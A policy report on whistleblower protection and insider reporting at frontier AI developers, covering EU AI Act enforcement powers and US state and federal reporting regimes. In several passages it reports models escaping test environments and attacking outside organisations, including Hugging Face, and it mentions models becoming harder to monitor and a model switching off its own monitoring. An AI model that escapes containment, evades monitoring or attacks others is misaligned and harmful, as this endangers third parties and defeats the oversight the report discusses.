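# Whistleblower protection and insider reporting at frontier AI developers

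## What insider reporting is and why AI law depends on it

Insider reporting is when someone who learns of a breach or a danger through their work tells someone with the power to deal with it. At the companies that build the most advanced AI models, a regulator may have no other way to find out that a safety document is false. Suppose one of these companies (a "developer") publishes a risk report saying that its staff tested whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and that it helped only slightly. In fact, the launch date was close and nobody ran the test. A journalist or an official could study the report for a week and find nothing wrong, because it would look the same if the test had been run. The few employees responsible for the test would know at once that the report was false.

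### Reporting, leaking and resigning

An insider is anyone who learns of a developer's conduct through work, including employees, contractors, suppliers and the outside evaluators who test models for developers. Insider reporting, commonly called whistleblowing, means giving specific information about a problem to a person or body with some responsibility for it, such as a manager, a compliance office or a public authority. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes the core example as an employee who notices that their employer is breaking the law and reports it to the authorities.

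Leaking differs from insider reporting in who receives the information. A journalist can publicise a problem, but neither journalists nor the public can inspect a company, demand its records or fine it. For example, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources warned Axios in November 2026 that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast.

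Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that they were worried about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Straits Times. Months later, OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked other organisations. The emails were insider reports made through the company's own hierarchy, and the public learned of them only after The New York Times had seen them. OpenAI says that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on issues people raise.

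Some insiders resign and then warn the public, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did in 2026. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites people close to negotiations on a bipartisan safety bill in the US Senate, who say Coxon's resignation was the main motive for the bill. KOA's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026) describes an essay by David Robinson, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. Robinson criticised the company's culture and argued for safety measures like those of the nuclear industry. A resignation can move politicians, but it may offer only a general judgement of the company, while an enforcement official needs a date, a document and a duty that somebody broke. Anyone who resigns also can no longer observe what the company does next.

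Insider reporting also differs from the incident reports that developers file themselves. California, for example, requires developers to notify the state of certain safety incidents, but the company's managers decide whether an event qualifies and how to describe it. An insider's report matters most when managers have decided wrongly or chosen not to report an incident.

### What the regulator cannot see

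Much of AI law consists of duties to write documents and run tests, which developers carry out themselves. In a guide to EU whistleblowing law for people who work with AI, Koivula and Koch write that policymakers often have limited information because the technology moves so fast, and that insiders can detect problems that outsiders would not readily observe.

California built this division of labour into SB 53, its law on frontier developers. The companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to produce evidence for later policy without fixing rules too early. The California Legislature acknowledged in the act (*California SB 53*, 2025) that "collective safety will depend in part on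 frontier developers taking due care".

Some of the resulting paperwork never reaches the public. In a summary that it updated in July 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, explains who receives each document under the frontier laws. Large developers in California publish a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and managing severe risks, and a report with each new model. They send their assessments of the risk from models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead, normally as quarterly summaries. In Europe, companies that have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary code on how to meet the duties in the EU's AI Act, send their full framework and model reports to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They publish a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

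An official with the full document can learn more than a reader of the summary, but is still relying on the developer's account of its own work. The Commission can demand more from a company, but somebody first has to suspect that there is something to ask for. A tip from an insider can raise that suspicion and make the request more specific. The Commission could then ask for the results file for the biological-weapons test, which is much better than asking the company to describe its testing.

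Outside checks narrow the gap somewhat. Signatories of the Code should engage independent evaluators for new frontier models, unless a model counts as similarly safe or safer. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. METR reads the Illinois law as requiring auditors to check whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. Such an auditor might well catch the missing test, but would be more likely to miss that staff had run a test half-heartedly, so that the model looked weaker than it is.

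Insiders know only part of what happens at a developer. A member of one evaluation team may not know that a contractor ran the same test a month earlier. An authority therefore has to treat an insider's report as a reason to look at the records, not as a finding.

### Which models and which laws

The laws at issue mostly concern frontier models, which are roughly the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use training compute as a stand-in, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. According to METR's summary of the thresholds, the AI Act's safety and security duties generally apply above 10^25 operations. The laws of California, New York and Illinois apply to companies that train a model with more than 10^26, ten times as many, and most of their duties apply only to companies with more than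 $500 million in yearly revenue.

The amount of calculation that went into a model is only loosely related to how dangerous the model is, so the AI Office can exempt a model above the European compute threshold or include one below it. Outsiders can estimate the number of operations, but the exact count is in the developer's records.

The table below shows the legal position in December 2026. The start dates for the AI Act's model rules and the state laws come from METR, and those for the Whistleblower Directive come from Koivula and Koch.

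| Law | What it is | Status | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | EU regulation on AI, with duties for developers of general-purpose models | In force | Model duties: 2 August 2025. Enforcement by the AI Office: 2 August 2026 |
| Whistleblower Directive | EU law that requires member states to protect people who report breaches of listed EU laws | In force through national laws | National laws due December 2021. Explicit cover for AI Act breaches: 2 August 2026 |
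| SB 53 | California's law on frontier developers | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York's law on frontier developers | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois's law on frontier developers | Enacted, not yet in effect | 1 January 2027. Framework and audit duties: 1 January 2028 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) | US federal bill against retaliation towards people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations | Bill | None |

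Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amendments bring the act into line with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Some provisions still differ markedly from California's, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The Illinois law is the newest of the three. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

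At federal level there is so far only a proposal. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA) in May 2025, and 22 groups later wrote to the chairman of the committee in charge to support it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

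Congress could also undo some of what the states have done. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The final wording would determine whether the states' whistleblower rules survive.

### Four tests for a useful report

People inside AI companies see many things that trouble them, but an authority can act on only some of these. Four tests, devised for this report, help to judge how well a given practice suits insider reporting. No statute or court uses them as a set.

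- A clear legal duty exists.
- Outsiders cannot see the breach.
- Documents or logs can show it.
- Some authority can act on it.

The missing biological-weapons test does well on all of these criteria. A large developer in California that breaks its own published framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so if the framework promised the test, the developer clearly had a duty to run it. Readers of the risk report cannot tell that anything is wrong. Model evaluations leave job records, saved outputs and a results file, so the developer would struggle to explain why none exist for the weeks in question, even though it is usually hard to prove that something never happened. California's attorney general can take up the case.

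The duty to publish a framework is just as clear, but anyone can see online when a developer hasn't published one, so an insider adds little.

Weak security is a more mixed case. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that one of the riskiest models has inadequate cybersecurity protection, in breach of Article 55 of the AI Act. Outsiders would rarely notice such a weakness before a theft. But "inadequate" is a matter of judgement, and the internal documents may show only that two teams of engineers disagreed in good faith.

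The fears that staff took to Axios do worst on these tests, at least when stated in general terms. A belief that an unreleased model is too dangerous may be correct, and may matter more than any missing document, but it does not identify a specific duty that an authority could enforce. The tests measure how much an authority can do with a report, not how serious the danger is.

The outcome also depends on the date. An engineer in New York who finds a false safety statement in December 2026 cannot report it as a breach of the RAISE Act, because the act's duties begin on 1 January 2027.

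### Person, content and recipient

An insider can still be fired for a report that passes all of these tests. Whether the law forbids retaliation, such as dismissal, demotion or a cut in pay, depends on who made the report, what it contained and who received it. A report that meets the law's conditions on all three is a protected disclosure. The Institute for Law & AI notes that real cases often differ from the core example on one of these points: the person is a contractor, the danger broke no law, or the information went to a manager or a media outlet.

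In the example of the missing test, suppose a California employee on the evaluation team sends the job records to the state's attorney general, with reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53. According to METR, California law protects that employee. If a supplier's engineer found and reported the same records, protection would depend on whether the relevant statute covers people other than employees. The Whistleblower Directive also covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff.

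If staff had instead run the test but used a weak method that no rule forbids, the danger to the public might be the same, but there would be no breach, and many laws would not protect an insider who reported it. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. An honest mistake weakens the insider's position less. Under the Directive, a person who had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true stays protected even if investigators later find no violation.

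Finally, the employee could send the records to a newspaper. EU law protects someone who goes straight to the press only in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or there is good reason to suspect that the authority is colluding with the company. Otherwise, the insider must first report inside the company or to an authority, and can go public if no adequate response comes, usually within three months.

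## How the European Commission gets information from model providers

The European Commission relies mostly on what developers tell it about themselves. The AI Act and the Code of Practice require developers ("providers" in EU law) to send it some information without being asked, and it also receives complaints. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to order a developer to hand over documents, open a model to testing, change its practices or take a model off the market. It can fine developers that refuse. The AI Office does most of this work.

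### What arrives without a demand

A developer that knows it is building one of the most advanced models must tell the Commission, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Act calls these general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their developers have extra duties on risk and security and must report serious incidents, and those that signed the Code also send in their safety frameworks and model reports. In each case, the company's own managers decide what information the AI Office receives.

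Companies that build products on somebody else's model, known as downstream providers, can complain that the model's developer has broken Articles 53 to 55 of the Act, which contain the duties on documentation, copyright, training-data summaries, risk and security. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to explain why they qualify, give their reasons and attach evidence where they can. A downstream company might notice that the documentation it received doesn't match how the model behaves, but it would not see that the developer had skipped a safety test.

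The public also has a complaint form, but the European Commission tells people not to use it for breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which cover developers' duties for general-purpose models. Members of the public therefore have no official form for reporting suspected breaches of those duties. Neither complaint channel is anonymous, but insiders can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

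A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also issue alerts. The Commission announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel and has to include reasons and relevant facts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. It allows the Commission to use its powers against the developer, and can lead the Commission to classify the model as having systemic risk. If a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. Most of the experts work in academia, so they usually see developers from the outside, as the AI Office does.

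### Dialogues and requests for information

The AI Office prefers to start by talking to developers. It has held "technical compliance dialogues" with them since 2025, and the European Commission expects to use its formal powers where these talks are not enough. The Act also provides for a more official "structured dialogue", which the AI Office may open before it sends a request for information, asks for access to a model or requires changes.

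In a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can formally demand the documents that the Act already requires a developer to draw up, and any additional information it needs to assess whether the developer complies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*, each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers can reply for it, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

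The fine for a bad answer is separate from any fine for the underlying breach. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently withholds information or gives a false answer, even if nobody ever proves that it broke its safety duties. The maximum is the same for both: €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports. The €15 million figure matters only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, 3 percent would be more than €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

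### What a tip changes

A developer answers a request by searching its own files. Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission no power to search the company's offices or question its engineers, so officials need a good idea of what to ask for.

In the example of the missing biological-weapons test, a tip lets the AI Office ask for the results file. A general question might produce a long, mostly true account of the testing programme instead. If the file exists, the developer can send it, which probably settles the matter. If it doesn't, the developer has to admit that or lie, and lying can lead to a separate fine.

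A tip can also show officials which of a developer's answers to doubt. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that an outside evaluator had full access to a new model. The AI Office would have no reason to question this until one of the evaluator's staff reported that the access lasted two days and covered only a weaker version. It could then ask for the contract and the access logs.

A very precise request for information can expose the whistleblower who prompted it. If only five people know that a certain file exists, managers who receive a request naming it can infer that one of the five has talked. The AI Office can reduce this risk by asking for a wider set of records, such as all test results from one quarter, or by putting the same question to several developers, though either approach gives its staff more to read.

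### Evaluating the model itself

If the documents don't provide enough information, or the scientific panel raises an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, which took effect on 10 August 2026, sets out the detailed rules.

When the Commission demands access, its decision must specify the technical means and the deadline. It can ask for:

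- the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model runs
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have

The Commission can get far more access to a model than a customer does. Customers usually use a model with its safeguards switched on, so they can't easily tell what it would do without them. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, because the developer could use those logs to see which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for.

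The experts must be independent. The Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and whether they have had contracts with one during at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the check could still exclude many candidates, because people who know how to test frontier models often learned by working with the companies that make them. Developers can object to an expert they consider unqualified or not independent.

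An insider can make an evaluation more useful by telling the AI Office which internal version of a model to ask for, or what kind of task brought out the dangerous behaviour. An evaluation can show how the model behaves now, but the Commission still needs the developer's records to find out whether the developer tested it at a particular time in the past.

### Required changes and fines

Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Instead, a developer may offer commitments during a structured dialogue. Christoph explains that the Commission can make these commitments legally binding and declare that no further action is needed, much as it does in competition cases.

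Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, officials can reopen a closed case if the developer breaks a binding commitment, or if the decision to close the case relied on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. An employee who sees the company breaking a commitment therefore has something specific to report, even after the case has closed.

In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as stopping a model from going on the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers. A tip before release could matter a great deal, because afterwards the Commission can only limit the damage.

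Fining a developer takes longer. The Commission opens proceedings and sends the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can use its information powers before it opens proceedings, so a company that has received a request for information is not necessarily facing them.

After the preliminary findings, the developer can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents cited in the findings, with confidential passages blacked out. A small number of named outside lawyers and experts can normally see the whole file unredacted, but they may not share its contents with the developer. The Commission can withhold a document from them only in exceptional circumstances, when the likely harm to the person who supplied it outweighs the developer's need to see it.

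Under the regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for such proceedings, including an insider, agrees that it may grant access to them in this way. The regulation has no special rule for documents from whistleblowers, though other EU rules protect whistleblowers' identities. A screenshot that shows a user name, or a file that only one team could open, may identify its source.

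The Commission has five years from the day of a breach to impose a fine. If the breach continues, the five years start when it stops. Each request for information, request for model access, invitation to a structured dialogue or opening of proceedings restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. Time that a case spends before the Court of Justice does not count. The Commission may therefore still be able to fine a company when an engineer comes forward three years after leaving, provided that the records still exist.

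### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in August 2026. Accounts of what it did vary, partly because there were two rounds of requests.

| | August requests | October requests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 24 August 2026 | By 9 October 2026 |
| Recipients | More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Subject | Safety, security, copyright and training data | Incidents in which the companies' models attacked other organisations |

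The date of 24 August comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. It is consistent with the Commission's own statements, since a spokesman had confirmed the requests by 26 August, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Some later reports begin their accounts on 1 September, when the Commission discussed the requests at its midday briefing, as *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) recounts.

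The Commission did not name the recipients. The spokesman spoke of more than 30 companies. But Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the scientific panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

Both descriptions can be right if the August letters came in different versions. TIC's en la Web describes one set of questions about the safety of the most advanced models and another about copyright and transparency. The second set went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data. Mätzler also writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Even so, some developers of advanced models received no safety questions. Virkkunen explained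 that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Receiving no questions in August is therefore not evidence that a company had satisfied the AI Office.

Virkkunen said in October that the safety questions covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), external evaluation, and how developers monitor the use of their models. Staff often know things about all three that a company's written policy leaves out. For example, a policy may describe a sealed test environment, while the engineers who run it know that somebody opened an internet connection to install software and never closed it.

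Each letter had to set a deadline, but the deadlines do not appear to be public. Mätzler notes that the letters, titled "Simple request for information", were less simple than the title suggests. They showed that the AI Office expected companies to already have their documents ready.

News reports often linked the August requests to the summer's security incidents, as Boursorama did in the headline *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The incidents may well have influenced the timing and the security questions, but they can't explain the copyright questions or why the Commission wrote to so many companies that weren't involved.

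The October requests were directly about the incidents in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model attacked three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported the October requests on 9 October.

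According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a Commission spokesperson later outlined questions to the two companies. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. It is unclear whether these questions were in the October letters or followed them.

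The first of those questions shows what insiders can add. A company can truthfully report every incident on its official list, but only its staff would know whether managers had left some events off the list by calling them test errors.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. But a Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Some headlines loosely called these requests an investigation.

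### Models that are not yet on the market

Both incidents happened while the companies were testing their models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the AI Act even covers a model that escapes from a test.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act's duties on model providers cover unreleased models, because the Act exempts research. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces alongside Article 91, excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Articles 53 and 55 apply to providers of general-purpose models, so if an unreleased model falls outside the definition, its developer has no duties under those articles for that model, even if a test goes badly.

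According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's plans take a broader view and told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this reading some support. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, release or use. The word "development" would be nearly redundant if these duties began only at release. The duty to notify the Commission also starts while a company is developing a model, and the power to order interim measures includes keeping a model off the market.

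None of this clearly overrides the definition. The notification duty may be a deliberate exception, and an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act it implements. "Development" in Article 55 might refer only to the earlier stages of models that a company later releases.

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer models in the EU, so they have continuing duties for those models whatever the status of the next one. The Commission may be able to base a case on these duties alone. If the same teams, security systems and risk procedures serve both current and unreleased models, an escape during a test is evidence that the procedures are weak. The questions about how the companies have changed their practices fit this narrower case. It looks easier to defend in court than a fine for the escape itself, though no court has yet ruled on either.

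Much then depends on facts known inside the companies, such as whether the model that escaped was a version of one already on sale, or whether the developer later released it without fixing the problem. Engineers who worked on the test could answer both questions in a few minutes. Because of the dispute, someone who reports a dangerous test may also turn out to have reported conduct that the Act does not cover.

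### Whether the AI Office has enough people

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in the months before its new powers began, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a question from a member of the European Parliament. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

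That is a small team to read risk reports, follow up incidents, talk to developers and judge their answers to its requests. Each large developer can assign many lawyers and engineers to a single reply. Christoph calls the AI Office "significantly underresourced relative to its mandate" and adds that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. He cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, which recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

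Christoph compares the AI Office with the Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. That team was larger and had experience from competition cases. It opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. So even if the AI Office starts quickly, it might not impose any penalties for some time.

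In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims, such as how much computing power a company used and what its evaluations found.

Insiders can help a small team decide which of hundreds of claims to check first. But tips take time to handle, because somebody has to read each one, work out whether it concerns a duty under the Act, protect the person who sent it and find a way to confirm it. If the AI Office lacks the staff to do that promptly, an insider may take a serious personal risk and see nothing happen for months.

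## How American authorities get information from frontier developers

American authorities have far fewer ways than the European Commission to get information from a developer. California, New York and Illinois each require developers to submit certain reports, but their frontier AI laws contain no clear equivalent of the Commission's power to request information. Federal officials see unreleased models mostly because companies agree to show them.

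### What California receives

Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services and send it quarterly summaries of risk from models they use internally.

A large developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority sooner. The report must give the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text of the act on CounselStack. A company whose model had switched off its own monitoring could cover all of this in a paragraph, without attaching logs or mentioning earlier near misses.

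Cal OES's page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, quotes a provision that lets a large developer replace the quarterly schedule for these summaries with another reasonable one by telling the office in writing. Because the office receives only a summary of each assessment, officials can't tell whether the company left out the most worrying result, though the people who wrote the full assessment could.

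Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same confidential portal, whereas the EU offers no public form for comparable breaches. An engineer could use the portal to report an incident that managers had kept quiet about. The attorney general would be a better recipient for a report about the missing biological-weapons test, because skipping a test is not in itself a critical safety incident.

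Incident reports and internal-use assessments are exempt from California's Public Records Act, according to the California Legislature's summary of the law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general can pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but journalists and employees cannot obtain them by request. An engineer who witnesses an incident therefore cannot check a public record to see whether the company reported it, and may have to choose between sending the state information it already has and trusting that a manager filed the report.

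### What California can demand

The Office of Emergency Services can't fine a developer that fails to report, so the attorney general has to sue the company for a civil penalty. SB 53 also gives the office no broad power to write rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, so it can't easily require incident reports to be longer or include logs.

SB 53 gives neither authority a specific power to order a developer to hand over test results or open a model to inspection. The attorney general can still get documents through subpoenas, which general state law allows in investigations, or through a lawsuit, in which the company must normally hand over relevant records. But the attorney general's staff would need a reason to investigate, which a well-written risk report won't give them.

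SB 53 therefore aims to have government bodies verify what companies claim, but does less to give them the tools to do so. In their Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend such verification and conclude that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

They also list what California still has to decide about applying such a law, including which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how to sort incoming information about incidents. The level of detail matters a great deal for insiders because if a framework promises only "appropriate testing" rather than a specific test, the company can argue that whatever it did was appropriate.

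Experts on these questions often move between the state, research organisations and the companies. One member of the report's writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. The state gains staff who can read a technical report critically, but it has to compete with the developers to hire them.

### New York and Illinois

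New York and Illinois largely copied California's approach. DLA Piper (2026) calls the three laws very similar in scope and substance, except that Illinois requires audits. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against fixing particular tests in a statute, but a weaker one against letting officials see the records of tests a company says it ran, because that power doesn't depend on which tests companies use.

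| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Specific power in the AI law to demand test records | None | None, but the office can write rules | None |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
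| Who can sue over a false risk report | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

New York's original bill would have let the attorney general read each company's full safety protocol and the public read a redacted version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, reports go to the new office instead. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, developers must keep redacted material for five years, but the redaction provisions don't give the office a right to read it.

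The new office has some room to ask for more. It can write rules to implement the act, although a rule can't go further than the act allows. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and the statement must contain "all the information required by the office". Those words, read broadly, might let the office ask for a list of safety tests. A developer would probably answer that the statement is a registration form, since the items the act lists are names, addresses, owners and contact people. The penalty for failing to file, or for not correcting false information, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is very little for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

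In New York, the office that receives the information is also separate from the attorney general, who can act on it. The office must consider passing incident reports and internal-risk summaries to the attorney general, but it doesn't have to pass them on. Illinois avoids part of this problem by sending incident reports to its attorney general from the start.

In both states, officials must review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public. An insider who uses the public form therefore has no guarantee that anyone will read the report. Staffing may be less of a problem than at the AI Office, because both states charge large developers for supervising them.

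Developers in New York and Illinois may eventually be able to follow a federal reporting standard instead of the state's own rules, if the state accepts it as equivalent. New York would still receive copies of the incident reports, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* allows the state to accept a federal standard that doesn't require any reports to Illinois. Illinois could therefore receive less information than it does under its own law.

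### The Illinois audit

Illinois will require an outside auditor to examine a developer's records each year, while California and New York do not, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

The act gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither can have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the rules and assess the developer's internal controls in detail.

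The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The act allows the developer to redact the report even if they ask to see it. The developer can't discard the full version until five years after it stops deploying the model, so the attorney general might be able to obtain it in a lawsuit.

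Developers can also require auditors to read documents on company premises and forbid them to take notes or keep copies. These restrictions are meant to protect trade secrets and security, which is reasonable when the documents describe how to steal or misuse a model. But an auditor who begins to doubt the final report months later may have only memory to rely on.

The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, model reports, internal-use summaries and false statements, but the duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section. An auditor might discover an unreported incident while checking whether the company followed its own framework, which must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents. But finding unreported incidents is not the auditor's main task, and employees who were on duty at the time are more likely to know about them.

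Illinois exempts incident reports, internal-risk assessments and unredacted audit reports from its Freedom of Information Act. It also tries to exempt reports from employees, but the text refers to reports made "under Section 30", which has nothing to do with employees, instead of Section 20, which contains the whistleblower rules. A court would probably treat this as a numbering mistake, but an employee deciding whether to contact the state would not want to rely on that.

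### Federal access by agreement

The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models under agreements with developers. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST. Developers often give it versions with reduced or no safeguards, which show more clearly what a model can do. Unlike the Commission, which can order this kind of access, CAISI depends on companies to offer it.

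President Trump's executive order of 1 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October 2026, argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

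Export controls are binding, but they are designed to regulate where technology can go, not to find out whether a company ran its safety tests. The Anthropic case shows that the government can also use them to take a model off the market. That power may help officials get answers, because a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks will hesitate to refuse a request.

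The White House discussed the voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others on 4 August. Forlini (2026) reported that day, in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, that the White House had no plans to publish the details, which only a select group of companies would know. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller developers were unhappy about this. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

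The secrecy makes it hard for an insider to use the framework. Suppose an employee knows that their company gave federal testers only four days with a new model. Without the text, the employee can't tell whether that breaks the company's promise.

### The September accord

Trump posted the text of the White House accord of 29 September on Truth Social. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. News reports use two names for it. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls it "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", while *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

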